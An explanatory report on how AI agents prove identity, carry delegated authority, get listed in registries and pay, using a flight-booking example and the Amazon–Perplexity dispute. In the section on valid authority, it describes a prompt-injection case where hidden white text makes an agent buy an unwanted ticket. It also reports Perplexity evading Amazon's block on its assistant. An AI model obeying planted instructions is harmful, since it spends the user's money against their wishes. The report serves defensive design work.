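In its dispute with Perplexity, Amazon could already identify the principal from the customer's account, but it also wanted to know which AI product was accessing its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity then declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

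According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and Perplexity released an update that evaded it within 24 hours. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyers sent a cease-and-desist letter accusing Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently, and Amazon sued in November.

Perplexity had a good reason not to identify its assistant, because Amazon would have used the information to block it, and better cryptography wouldn't change that. Web Bot Auth would also be awkward to use with Comet. ChatGPT Agent works in a browser on a hosted machine, where its provider can keep a signing key, but Comet's requests come from the customer's computer. If every copy of Comet contained the same key, a customer could extract it. If each copy had its own key, the key would identify the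 customer. Perplexity could instead sign each request on its servers, but this would add a delay.

The August ruling depended on the same design because, as Ropes & Gray stress, only the customer's browser contacted Amazon, not Perplexity's servers. The ruling left Amazon's terms of service enforceable, so Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the customers. If it could, an identifier that named the customer would expose them to a lawsuit over their choice of browser.

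On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw, but the ruling stood and the case has returned to the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges with a statement that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal if the statement was about which computers contact Amazon.

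Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said earlier that Muse cannot see passwords. An Amazon spokesperson said that such agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". A shared protocol could help with the first of these demands, but whether a shop may turn away a customer's agent is a question for courts and legislators. Until they settle it, providers whose agents are unwelcome have little reason to adopt one.

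Amazon has commercial motives too. It complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, and Flanagan notes that agents threaten some business models by buying exactly what their users need without seeing advertisements. A site could therefore use an identity system introduced for security to keep out competitors.

### Linking a person's activities

Flanagan worries mainly about the people behind the agents. Websites and data brokers already track browsing, but an agent's requests may also reveal what its user is trying to achieve and under what constraints. She gives the example of someone who asks for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline, the hotel and the payment company each need only part of this information, but if they all see the same identifier, they can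 combine the parts.

The simplest way to protect users' privacy is to identify the provider and leave the user out. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individual people and against long-lived, globally unique identifiers. A provider's address shared by millions of users reveals little about any of them. But somebody who runs a personal agent from their own website would be recognisable everywhere, so this protection favours large providers.

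A user can also have a different decentralised identifier for each service. The airline and the hotel then can't match identifiers, although they can still match an email address or a card number.

Selective disclosure limits what a credential reveals. In one common method, the issuer combines each fact, such as the traveller's name or a spending limit, with a random number, hashes the result, and signs the list of hashes. To prove the spending limit to an airline, the agent reveals only that fact and its random number. The airline recomputes the hash and finds it in the signed list, but learns nothing about the name. However, the signature is the same each time, so two companies that compare records can still tell that they dealt with the same person. The issuer can prevent this by supplying a batch of single-use credentials. More advanced cryptography lets the agent produce a fresh proof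 for each service from one credential. Checking for revocation can still compromise privacy if the airline has to ask the issuer about each credential, because the issuer then learns where the traveller shops.

A proof of personhood shows that a distinct human is behind an account without revealing who. The person proves once to an issuer, through documents or a body scan, that they haven't enrolled before. Their software can then create one unlinkable pseudonym for each service. An airline could use this to limit discounted tickets to one per person, however many agents that person runs, which would make false names much less useful. People could still sell or lend their credentials, and the issuer would have to be good at catching people who enrol twice.

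None of this helps someone with a claim against an anonymous agent very much. Chan and colleagues' number-plate arrangement would help, but the intermediary could then link the user's activities, and so could anyone who broke into its records or had the power to demand them. The designers of an identity system have to choose whether to make agents traceable to their users. The choice is narrower for a flight, because the traveller's agent can compare fares anonymously but the airline needs the passenger's name to issue the ticket.

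## Delegated authority

Even if the airline knows which company runs the traveller's agent and which customer the agent serves, it doesn't know whether that customer agreed to buy a business-class ticket. Security engineers call checking who sent a request authentication, and checking what the sender may do authorisation. An employee's badge, similarly, shows where she works but not whether she may sign the company's contracts.

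Delegation means passing limited authority from a principal to an agent, or from one agent to another. The crudest way to give an agent authority is to give it a password, but this lets it do anything the account holder can do. An agent with a traveller's airline password can book a seat, but it can also cancel other bookings and spend the air miles.

### Access tokens and token exchange

OAuth was designed to avoid sharing passwords. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, notes that it is nearly two decades old and that anyone who has let an app read their calendar has probably used it. If the traveller has an account with the airline, it works roughly like this:

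1. The agent sends the traveller to the airline's sign-in page, along with a list of the permissions it wants. These are called scopes, and might include "see bookings" and "make bookings".
2. The traveller signs in on that page, so the agent never sees the password, and approves or refuses the scopes.
3. The airline's authorisation server, which issues permissions, sends back a one-time code. The agent trades the code for an access token, a string of data that represents the permission.
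4. The agent attaches the token to each request.
5. The airline's booking system checks that the token is genuine, has not expired, is meant for that system and covers the requested action.

Many of these are bearer tokens, which Flanagan compares to cash because whoever holds one can use it. Tying a token to a private key, as WIMSE's designs do, guards against its use by someone who has stolen it.

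Scopes tend to be broad. A scope such as "make bookings" covers both a $90 economy seat and a $4,000 first-class one. An extension to OAuth allows more detailed permissions, such as a maximum price, but the agent and the airline first have to agree on what those permissions mean.

The traveller's token is also valid only for the system it was issued for, so the booking agency's agent can't use a token for the agency's system at the airline. OAuth addresses this with token exchange, in which the agent presents its token to an authorisation server and requests a new one that the airline will accept. If the server grants the request, the new token can take one of two forms.

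Under impersonation, the new token names only the traveller, so the airline's system can't tell the agent from its user. A delegation token names the traveller as the customer and the agency's agent as the party acting for them. The airline can then set a lower spending limit for agents, or block this one without blocking the traveller. An assistant that works inside the traveller's logged-in browser, as Perplexity's does on Amazon, has much the same effect as impersonation, although it involves no token exchange.

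A delegation token can also list earlier agents in the chain, but the specification tells services to treat those names as informational and base their decisions only on the customer and the current agent. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) objects that a service therefore can't check for itself that the authority shrank at every step or that the customer stayed the same. The service has to trust the server that issued the token.

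### Three hops to a ticket

Suppose the traveller allows their agent to buy one economy ticket for less than $400. The agent passes the job to the agency's agent, which passes it to the airline's agent. The airline's agent then places the order with the airline's ticketing system. Each agent may narrow the authority it received but may not widen it.

| Hop | Who grants | Who receives | What the grant allows |
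|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traveller | Traveller's agent | One economy ticket under $400 |
| 2 | Traveller's agent | Agency's agent | One economy ticket under $380, leaving on 12 March |
| 3 | Agency's agent | Airline's agent | One refundable economy ticket under $350, leaving on 12 March |

One way to make this checkable is for each party to sign a grant that includes the recipient's public key and a hash of the previous grant. The ticketing system can then check the whole chain. A refundable economy seat at $340 on 12 March satisfies all three grants. If the agency's agent had written "business class under $900" in the third grant, the system would refuse because $900 exceeds the second grant's $380 limit and business class isn't economy. Each grant after the first must allow only purchases that the previous grant also allows.

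This would have stopped the original business-class booking, but only if somebody had turned "cheap" into a limit. It also has gaps; for example, the word "one" is hard to enforce. The traveller's agent could give the same grant to two agencies, and each could buy a ticket from a different airline. Both chains would be valid, because neither airline can see the other's sale. Preventing this requires a shared record of what the agents have already bought, or a means of payment that works only once.

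The parties also have to agree on whether premium economy counts as economy and whether the $400 includes a suitcase. An airline that can check the chain can also read it, so it learns from the first grant that the customer will pay almost $400, which few people would volunteer while shopping. The traveller's agent could avoid this by collecting offers first and asking for authority to accept one of them.

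### Grants from another organisation

Reece's text is an individual draft addressed to the WIMSE working group. It proposes no mechanism, but lists ten requirements that a mechanism should meet. Besides checking that no grant is wider than the last, the airline would need to establish that:

- the agent presenting the chain holds the key named in the final grant, so that a stolen copy is useless;
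- no agent along the way has replaced the traveller with a different principal;
- the traveller is entitled to the particular thing the agent wants to use or change;
- the authority is still in force;
- a person has approved the action, if the grant requires it.

Checking what the traveller is entitled to do matters because of what security researchers call the confused deputy problem. An agent with permission to change bookings might be tricked into changing a stranger's booking, and an airline that checks only the agent's permission would allow the change. Giving the agent the same permissions as the traveller would protect the stranger, but anyone who took over the agent would then control the traveller's whole account.

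A single company can manage most of this for its own agents, but the airline has a harder problem when it receives a grant signed with a key it has never seen. Reece distinguishes obtaining such a key from knowing whose it is. Software can fetch the key automatically, as in Web Bot Auth, but somebody has to verify that it belongs to a real company, whatever the protocol. This needs to happen only once if the company signs each new key with the old one.

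Even a genuine company may be wrong about its customer. If the agent provider manages the traveller's key, the airline depends on the provider to confirm that the traveller exists and agreed to the purchase. A dishonest provider could invent the traveller and the consent, and the chain would still pass verification.

Having the airline contact the provider about every purchase would slow down each sale, stop sales whenever the provider's servers failed, and create the same privacy problem as asking an issuer about each credential. Reece would instead have the airline decide from the chain itself and saved copies of keys and cancellation lists, although this makes it harder to cancel authority quickly.

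According to Reece, no widely deployed mechanism does all this, though there are many proposals. Pidlisnyi (2026) observes that when one agent gives a task to a specialist and the specialist calls a tool, the record of who authorised the call disappears. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) and *Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)* (Baur, 2026) both pass signed authorisation from agent to agent without a central authority. All three proposals are individual drafts. The cryptography is fairly ordinary, so the harder task will probably be getting thousands of companies to accept one format and agree on whose keys to trust.

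### NIST's concept paper

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has chosen to begin with agents inside organisations. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to test how well existing identity standards work for agents. It suggested three uses of agents: helping office staff with everyday tasks, analysing security information, and developing and deploying software.

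Much of the paper consists of questions for the public. Some, such as how to issue and replace keys, have familiar answers in ordinary software. Others are harder because an agent chooses its own steps. Security engineers normally give a program only the permissions it needs, a rule called least privilege. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply this rule when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. They also ask what happens when an agent combines data from several sources, since an employee might be allowed to see each source but not the combined answer. Other questions are how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how it might convey what it intends, and how to tie its actions to a human's approval.

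The standards under consideration include MCP, OAuth, SPIFFE, OpenID Connect (which adds sign-in to OAuth) and two standards for managing accounts and access rules. NIST plans to produce a practice guide based on working examples it would build from commercial products, so the guide would show companies how to combine existing tools rather than define a new protocol.

Comments closed on 2 April. Galluzzo (2026), one of the concept paper's four authors, reports more than 600 formal responses and says they have shaped a planned demonstration project. Both claims appear in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the abstract of a conference talk scheduled for 10 November. So many responses show that companies care about the problem, but they may still disagree on a solution.

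Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial work and mention agents for individuals and the public only as a later possibility, so the traveller would have to wait in any case. Starting with a company's own agents is sensible because the company can control both those agents and its systems.

### The Personal Agent Protocol and PACT

The Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, has each company issue its own grants instead of accepting foreign ones. Meta and Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, announced it on 6 October 2026. The protocol's website, *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, describes today's choice as all or nothing: either a company blocks an agent, or the agent signs in as its user and can do anything the user can. Poppy adds levels in between. In the site's hotel example, any agent may search for rooms,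 and an agent whose user has signed in may also see reservations and, with the user's approval, book a room.

A participating company publishes a file at a fixed address on its website. The file lists the permissions the company offers and the ways a user's agent can access its services, which may be web pages, software interfaces or the company's own agent. The user normally signs in on the company's page through OAuth and chooses which permissions to grant.

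The 9 October draft of the Personal Agent Protocol offered users only two permissions, reading and writing. Version 1.0 followed on 13 November. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, shows a sample file in which a company names its own permissions. The file has separate permissions for viewing orders, changing orders and saved addresses, and it marks changes to orders as irreversible. Turkish Airlines already lets agents look up fares and retrieve a booking using its number and the passenger's surname. Agents can also search for business-class upgrades for members of the airline's loyalty scheme, who approve an upgrade before payment.

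This is better than sharing a password, but it covers only one agent dealing with one company. If the traveller's agent uses Poppy at the booking agency, the traveller's permission applies there but doesn't cover the agency's later order to the airline. The traveller's agent could avoid the extra step by ordering directly from the airline.

Companies may also let an agent sign in with the user's email and password. They can restrict what the agent may do in that session, but the agent then has a password that might also work on the ordinary website. Reece warns more generally that a valid grant shows what the agent presented, but does not show that the grant controlled what the agent did if the agent had another way in.

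Poppy's launch partners included Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. An independent tracker, poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), records that 35 more backers joined three days later, including OpenAI, Visa and Cloudflare. By version 1.0 there were over 100 backers. As of mid-October, the tracker had found no mention of Anthropic, Google or Amazon. Amazon's absence is unsurprising, since it had just begun to block Meta's assistant Muse, which now looks for a Poppy file on every site it visits.

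Being a partner can involve very little, though. Sierra listed the lender Synchrony among companies adopting the protocol, but PyTorchKR points out that, according to the announcement, Synchrony is only exploring it. Sierra also said that every Shopify store publishes a Poppy file automatically. When PyTorchKR checked three stores on 17 November, all three files followed version 0.4, which an agent built only for version 1.0 cannot use. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that Stripe and Shopify also support a rival protocol from Visa, so some of these companies probably don't want to commit to a single protocol.

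Poppy's closest rival, the Personal Agent Consent & Trust Protocol (PACT), appeared on the same day. It comes from Decagon, which competes with Sierra, and Instinct, which is also a Poppy launch partner. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) compares the two protocols, which both deal with whether a customer has authorised an agent. PACT focuses on a customer's agent talking to a company's agent and also covers the agent's identity, while Poppy extends to web pages and other software interfaces. Decagon has since joined Poppy's working group, and the tracker now treats PACT as material for that group rather than a competitor, "at least on paper".

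Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, expects most customers to accept whatever permissions a company recommends, making the default the standard in effect. If he is right, the intermediate levels will protect people only where the recommended setting is cautious.

### Valid authority, wrong ticket

An agent can stay within its authority and still do something its principal would not have wanted. One cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Suppose the traveller's agent opens a page of airline reviews where an attacker has written, in white type, that the traveller prefers a particular nonrefundable $399 ticket for a 5 a.m. flight. The agent buys the ticket. The airline has no reason to refuse, because the purchase is for one economy ticket under $400 and every signature is valid.

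This can happen without an attack on the agent. A traveller who writes "3/4" may mean 3 April, but the agent may book 4 March. The grant in the second hop would then be correctly signed but contain the wrong date, and every later agent would follow it.

Reece puts both problems outside the draft's scope because limits on authority determine what an agent is permitted to do, not how well it reasons. Limits can still greatly reduce the loss. If the misled agent could use a saved card with $5,000 of credit, the attacker might get all of it, but under the traveller's grant the agent can spend at most just under $400 on a ticket. Booth and colleagues therefore ask how to reduce the damage from a successful injection, as well as how to prevent one.

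### Signing the traveller's intent

Several proposals would have the principal sign a statement of what they want, so that a service need not rely on the agent's account of it. A traveller, for example, could sign limits in advance on what the agent may book. If those limits excluded business class, an airline that issued a business-class ticket could hardly argue that the traveller had authorised it. Signed payment mandates apply the same approach to purchases.

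However, a signature covers only what the traveller thought to mention, and the traveller in this example forgot about refunds. It also works best with terms that a computer can check. A signed request for "a cheap flight" proves that the traveller used those words, but the ticketing system can't test a fare against "cheap". Somebody, often the agent, has to translate the words into limits. If the agent sets the wrong limits and the traveller approves them at a glance, the signature could make the agent's mistake look like the traveller's decision, which might leave the traveller worse off in a dispute than having no signature.

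The alternative is for the person to approve the exact purchase at the last moment. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes an extension to the Poppy draft in which the company proposes a consequential action, the person approves that exact version, and the agent confirms. The traveller would see "business class, no cancellation" before paying and could refuse. This catches both misled agents and honest misunderstandings, as long as the traveller reads the screen and the agent can't alter what it displays.

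Those conditions are hard to meet. Reece distinguishes between what text an approval covers, whether that text ever appeared on a screen, and whether the person understood it. A signature on the text establishes only the first. And if the agent has the traveller's own credentials, no record can prove that the traveller, rather than the agent, approved the purchase.

Each approval should also work only once, or an agent could reuse it to buy a second ticket. A refused request should not use up the approval, because an attacker could then submit slightly wrong orders to make the traveller approve the same flight repeatedly. If the connection fails after the airline receives the order, the airline has to find out whether it issued the ticket before anyone retries.

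The requirement to get approval must also be passed down the chain of delegation, so that the agency's agent can't drop the traveller's instruction to check before buying. Reece includes reports from two independent projects that tie an approval to an exact action, but neither yet carries the requirement fully through the delegated authority. Poppy's signed approvals are still only planned, according to PyTorchKR.

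Exact approval also uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. Checking the final offer for a single ticket that can't be cancelled takes the traveller a few seconds and is clearly worth it. But someone whose agent makes fifty small purchases a day would soon approve them without reading, and would do better with a low spending limit and sellers that accept returns.

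## Names, registries and discovery

A traveller's agent that can prove whom it serves and what it may buy still has to find somebody to buy from. If it looks for a booking agency it has never used, it may consult several kinds of list:

- A name identifies one thing within a system. The domain name system makes sure that only one party at a time controls a given domain, but that party may be dishonest or have picked a misleading name.
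- A directory holds entries that anyone can look up, usually written by the people they describe. At best, its operator has checked that the writer controls the name on the entry.
- A search index ranks entries against a request. A high rank means that the operator's software judged the entry relevant, or that somebody paid for the position.
- An official register is a list that the law requires, such as a national register of companies. A false or missing entry can lead to a fine.

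Operators use the word "registry" for all of these, so the word alone doesn't tell the agent how far to rely on an entry.

### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties each agent to an internet domain. The original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), was for a universal directory that would both name agents and help others find them. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, leave the finding to independent search services. If the booking agency wanted to register its agent, the process would go roughly like this:

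1. The agency sends a registration authority its domain, the version number of its software, an address where the agent takes requests, and a public key.
2. The registration authority asks the agency to publish a particular value in the domain's records or on its website. Only somebody who controls the domain can do this, and ordinary web certificates already depend on the same test.
3. The agency receives two certificates. One is the usual certificate for a website. The other ties the agent's key to its ANS name, which combines the domain with the version number.
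4. The registration authority signs an entry and adds it to a transparency log, a public list in which anyone can detect later changes or deletions. It can still cancel the registration after this, but it can't erase it.
5. The agency adds records to its domain that point to the agent's description and to the log entry.
6. When the traveller's agent connects, it checks the website certificate. It can also compare that certificate with a fingerprint in the domain's records, and confirm that the log contains the registration.

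The agency can likewise ask the traveller's agent for its ANS certificate. Courtney and colleagues call the three levels of checking bronze, silver and gold. These levels describe how thoroughly the visitor checked, so a swindler's agent can still pass a gold check.

In the paper's opening example, an attacker registers a domain that resembles a supplier's, and a company's payment agent has to decide whether to send it $50,000. Because the attacker controls the look-alike domain, they can register it with ANS and pass every check in the basic process. To detect the fraud, the payment agent would need to know the supplier's real domain beforehand or check a link to a legal organisation, such as a legal entity identifier. ANS makes that link optional.

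ANS also tries to address the unannounced model swaps that most identity schemes miss. It requires a new registration for every change to the software, but the log records only what the agent's operator declares. Outside monitors can detect when the agent's published description no longer matches the log, but they can't see the code. ANS leaves proof of what is actually running to future work.

GoDaddy's *Discover Verified AI Agents*, the site of a working Agent Name Service (ANS) registry, promises "No more uncertainty about who operates an agent or what it actually does". The checks identify an agent's operator only as far as a domain reveals its owner, and they don't establish what the agent does. The ANS project's own page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, is more careful and leaves applications to decide what an identified agent may do.

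ANS also names products rather than running copies. Under the April draft, a registration authority is expected to handle 1,000 registrations an hour and to activate a typical one within two minutes. This would probably be enough for companies that release new versions every week, but it would be far too slow for short-lived sub-agents.

GoDaddy can sell the agency its domain, check that the agency controls it, issue the website certificate and keep the log. Courtney of GoDaddy and colleagues acknowledge that if one company runs both the registration authority and the log, an intruder could forge entries with no independent check. Their main remedy is to publish summaries of the log on a ledger that the company doesn't control.

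The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took on ANS on 10 November, after announcing in June that it intended to. It says the specification now consists of seven documents under a technical steering committee and has the support of eleven organisations. The documents are still drafts. A directory from AGNTCY, another of the foundation's projects, can already verify ANS identities, which is evidence that the software is compatible but not that many agents use it.

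商傳媒's *Linux 基金會推 AI 代理身分標準 攜手 11 家科技巨頭防偽冒* (2026) names nine of ANS's supporters. At least five of them, GoDaddy, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Infoblox and Radix, sell domain names, certificates or related services. Sine, GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, argues publicly for ANS in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (2026). These companies would gain if every agent needed a domain, but a domain is cheap and every airline already has one, so their commercial interest isn't a strong reason to reject the design.

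### Agent cards, search and the MCP Registry

An A2A agent card is the simplest kind of listing, because it sits on the agency's own website and nobody has to approve it. However, the traveller's agent can fetch the card only if it already knows the agency's domain. A related Linux Foundation project, DNS-AID, publishes agents' addresses through the domain name system. According to Linux Foundation material, ANS adds a layer of verification on top. This combination helps an agent connect to a company it has already identified, but it doesn't help much with a request like "find me a cheap flight", which doesn't name a company.

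Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) addresses that request. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) observes that people now install each tool by hand, and that most models choose among tools by reading every description at once. These methods work for twenty tools but not for a million. Under ARD, the agency would describe its agent once, on its own domain, and independent search services would collect the descriptions as search engines collect web pages. The traveller's agent would send its request to a search service and get back a shortlist. The August version, 0.91, is still a proposal.

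A search service can consider who published an entry and how much others use it, which is more than a card offers. It also gains a lot of influence, because an agent may well take the first result that fits, whereas a person might scroll through several booking sites. Some directories already sell prominence. MCP Servers, which lists more than 9,800 servers for people to browse, has sponsored entries among its featured ones. If search services for agents do the same, the traveller's agent will need to tell which results are advertisements.

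The MCP Registry is the official list of MCP servers. Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced it as a single source of information, reported by the servers' publishers, that other lists would build on. For example, a public marketplace might add ratings, and a bank might keep a private list of servers its staff may use. Publishers must prove that they control the account or domain they publish under, so a stranger cannot publish under an airline's domain. The registry holds descriptions of servers rather than their software, and the Model Context Protocol documentation leaves scanning the code for security problems to others.

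*The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, published by the Model Context Protocol project, describes the registry as "quite permissive". The maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, so a server that works but gives bad advice can stay. Publishers can't currently delete their listings or edit a version after publishing it, according to the project's FAQ. An abandoned server may therefore stay listed for a long time. The registry is still in preview, and its maintainers warn that they may reset the data.

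### What 78,140 listings measure

AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* counted 78,140 MCP listings on 5 December 2026, nearly all of them from the official registry. It found download figures for only 24,806 and describes adoption of the other 53,334 (68%) as unknown, "not zero". An airline that runs an MCP server on its own computers, for example, offers nothing to download, so even heavy use by agents would not show up in download figures.

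The downloads it did measure are hard to interpret too. They came to 99 million over 30 days, and ten listings accounted for 65% of them. Two of those ten, with 6.9 million downloads between them, name general-purpose packages that many kinds of software install. Two Amazon listings show the same figure, 1,289,880, probably because both name the same package. No MCP registry, including the official one, publishes usage, so registry data can't show how many servers are in use.

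Other counts are much lower. Dominion Observatory's *The State of MCP* (2026) found 22,561 servers in June after removing duplicates across the major registries. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* gives over 21,000 for one directory and over 23,000 for another. The number of servers may have more than tripled since Dominion Observatory's June count, or the higher count may treat duplicates differently.

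A busy server can be missing from a catalogue. *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI* (2026) reports that calls to the MCP server of Neon, a database company, had grown by about 14% a week since August. The catalogue that published the report had no entry for the server.

Even one organisation can struggle to count its own MCP connections. Trent (2026), in *Going Deeper*, describes a company where one Microsoft administration page showed 122 MCP connections and another showed 5 MCP servers. Both counts were correct because the first page listed connectors that were available or switched on, while the second listed servers that the security software could detect.

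### Who governs domain names

ANS, ARD and agent cards all use domain names, so they depend on how the domain name system is run. The root, at the top of that system, is a fairly short file that lists every top-level domain, such as .com or .fr, and the servers responsible for it. Those servers keep track of the names under that domain.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit founded in 1998, coordinates the root. It contracts with registry operators, such as Verisign for .com, and accredits the registrars, such as GoDaddy, that sell names to the public. National managers run country domains like .fr with much more freedom. The US government had the final say over changes to the root until October 2016, when it handed that role to ICANN and the companies, engineers, governments and users who take part in it.

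Registrars generally sell a name to whoever asks first, which soon led to squatting. In 1995 Dennis Toeppen registered panavision.com and asked Panavision, the camera company, for $13,000 to give it up. Panavision had to sue, and won on appeal in 1998. The following year ICANN adopted a cheaper procedure. A trademark owner must show that the domain is confusingly similar to the trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. A panel can then cancel or transfer the domain, but can't award damages.

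The World Intellectual Property Organization, which hears the most domain-name disputes, charges at least $1,500 per case and takes about two months to decide. A squatter can register a name for about $10, and a fake booking agent might need it for only an afternoon. The dispute procedure also covers only trademark claims, so it can't help with an agent that sells bad tickets under a name it has the right to use.

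Courtney and colleagues leave fees, name allocation and the arbitration of disputes to a later paper. Because ANS names contain domain names, most disputes over who should have a name could go through the existing procedure for domain names, which is an advantage over inventing a new set of names. But if the agency forgets to renew its domain, a stranger can buy it and may appear to have the agency's good reputation. ANS tries to prevent this by rechecking who controls the domain at each renewal and new version, and by monitoring ownership records. When control changes, the registration authority must cancel the old registration.

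ICANN has been reluctant to use the root against anyone. In 2022, after the Russian invasion, Ukraine asked it to revoke Russia's domain, .ru. ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the system working rather than to punish. Courts have been more willing to act against names at the level below. In 2012 American prosecutors took over the .com name of Bodog, an online gambling company that had used a Canadian registrar. They needed only the compliance of Verisign, the Virginia company that runs the .com registry. An agent identified by a .com name could lose its identity the same way, wherever its provider is based.

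### Drake's separate registry

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes creating new names for agents while keeping the structure of the domain name system. A governance authority would have ICANN's role, registry operators would have Verisign's, and competing registrars would enrol agents. Organisations could also issue identities under their own domains without the central authority.

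An agent enrols by proving it holds the key in a hardware security chip, and the registry operator makes sure no other registrar has enrolled the same chip. Creating a thousand false identities would therefore take a thousand devices. The draft also accepts virtual chips, which cloud companies create in software, but these are a weaker obstacle to false identities. Agents without a chip can join at a lower level of trust.

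Drake describes the registry as "a birth certificate office, not a police department". An identity is permanent, even after fraud, and each service decides how to treat an agent with a bad record. Registrars can disable a chip's link to the identity, or the handle (a readable name) that they sell with it. Handles aren't transferable, so squatters can't make their usual income from resale, but somebody could still use a misleading handle to impersonate an airline. The restriction would also inconvenience a booking agency's owner who wanted to sell the business along with its agent's name. This version of the draft expired on 24 November.

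### Registers required by law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which a line of text on the screen can do. Courtney and colleagues read too much into it when they cite it as evidence that regulators are moving towards mandatory, verifiable identity for agents.

The same law does create an official register, an EU database in which companies must enter most high-risk AI systems before putting them on the market. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, such as hiring, credit scoring or marking exams. An agent that sorts job applications would therefore need an entry, but one that books flights would not. Providers supply the information themselves, including their contact details and the system's purpose, and an entry does not certify quality. The public cannot see the part of the database that covers uses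 such as policing and migration. The duty to register was due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these high-risk uses to as late as December 2027.

An entry would help a rejected job applicant find the company behind the system, but not help a website identify a visiting agent, because the law doesn't require the entry to include a key that software can check.

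China's rules are broader in some respects. Since 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to file details with the internet regulator, and the authorities have since extended this requirement to generative AI services for the public. These filings also cover a company's service rather than each agent that uses it.

### Who can refuse or remove an entry

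| System | Who writes the entry | What somebody checks first | Who can refuse or remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | The agent's operator | Nothing | The operator, or whoever controls its domain or website |
| ARD | The agent's operator | Depends on the search service | Each search service, in its own results |
| ANS | The registration authority, from the operator's details | Control of the domain | The registration authority |
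| MCP Registry | The server's publisher | Control of an account or domain | The registry's maintainers |
| Drake's registry | A registrar | The hardware chip, if there is one | Nobody can remove an identity, but registrars can disable handles and chips |

A central registry makes removal fast. If the MCP Registry's maintainers find malware in a server, they can remove its listing once, and the lists that copy from the registry can then be updated to match. A mistaken removal would spread just as easily, though a company that trusts the removed server may keep its own entry for it in a private list.

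If there are several registers, an agency that one refuses can apply to another. A swindler can do the same, so somebody has to decide which registers to accept. In the planned federation of ANS, the software that checks agents would download a list of approved registration authorities from a single federation registry. Whoever maintains that list would have a position much like ICANN's. Drake openly gives the job to the governance authority.

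Well-known companies can most easily do without a shared register. The traveller's agent can go straight to a large airline's domain and read its card there. A small, little-known agency depends on search services, any of which can drop it from their results even if its card hasn't changed. Unfamiliar sellers therefore benefit most from a shared register, but they are also the most exposed if the register's operator makes a mistake.

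The April draft of ANS has some protection against such mistakes. Monitors that find a mismatch can only report it, and the registration authority is not allowed to act on one monitor's report alone. If several monitors agree and the authority confirms the mismatch itself, it publishes a notice and search services hide the agent. The authority can reverse this later, whereas a cancelled registration is final. Until the promised paper on arbitration appears, though, an agency that disappears from the results in the middle of the holiday season has nobody independent to appeal to under the draft.

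## Payments by agents

Once the traveller's agent has found an airline and shown what it is allowed to buy, it has to pay, most likely by card. When a person buys a ticket online, the airline passes the card details to a payment processor, which sends them through a card network such as Visa to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. The issuer approves or declines the charge within seconds. If the customer later disputes the charge, the issuer can take the money back from the airline, which is called a chargeback.

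### What cards assume about the buyer

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to support purchases made by AI agents. According to AP2's documentation, payment systems assume that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website.

When a traveller buys a plane ticket online, the click is fairly weak evidence of consent, but it suggests that somebody saw the price and the cancellation terms. When an agent clicks, the airline learns only that a program with access to the card did so. The traveller may have approved this ticket, a general plan or nothing.

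Issuers and shops also look for signs of fraud, such as an unfamiliar device, an odd location or a form filled in faster than anyone can type. An agent running in a data centre may show all of these signs when making a legitimate purchase. But if a shop relaxes its checks to let agents in, it also helps thieves who use software to test stolen card numbers.

Under dispute rules, the outcome mostly depends on whether the cardholder or a thief made the purchase, and whether the seller delivered it. The rules don't clearly cover a purchase that the cardholder's own software made by mistake.

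Cards are also too expensive for very small payments. A standard American rate for small online sellers is 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the fee on a one-cent purchase would be 30 times the price. Asking a person to approve the purchase would be expensive too. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* assumes that a confirmation takes 5 to 15 seconds and that the person's time is worth $25 an hour, so each approval would cost between 3 and 10 cents.

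An agent can still pay with the card saved in the traveller's airline account. The payment will usually go through, and the gaps matter only if something goes wrong.

### A $340 ticket through AP2

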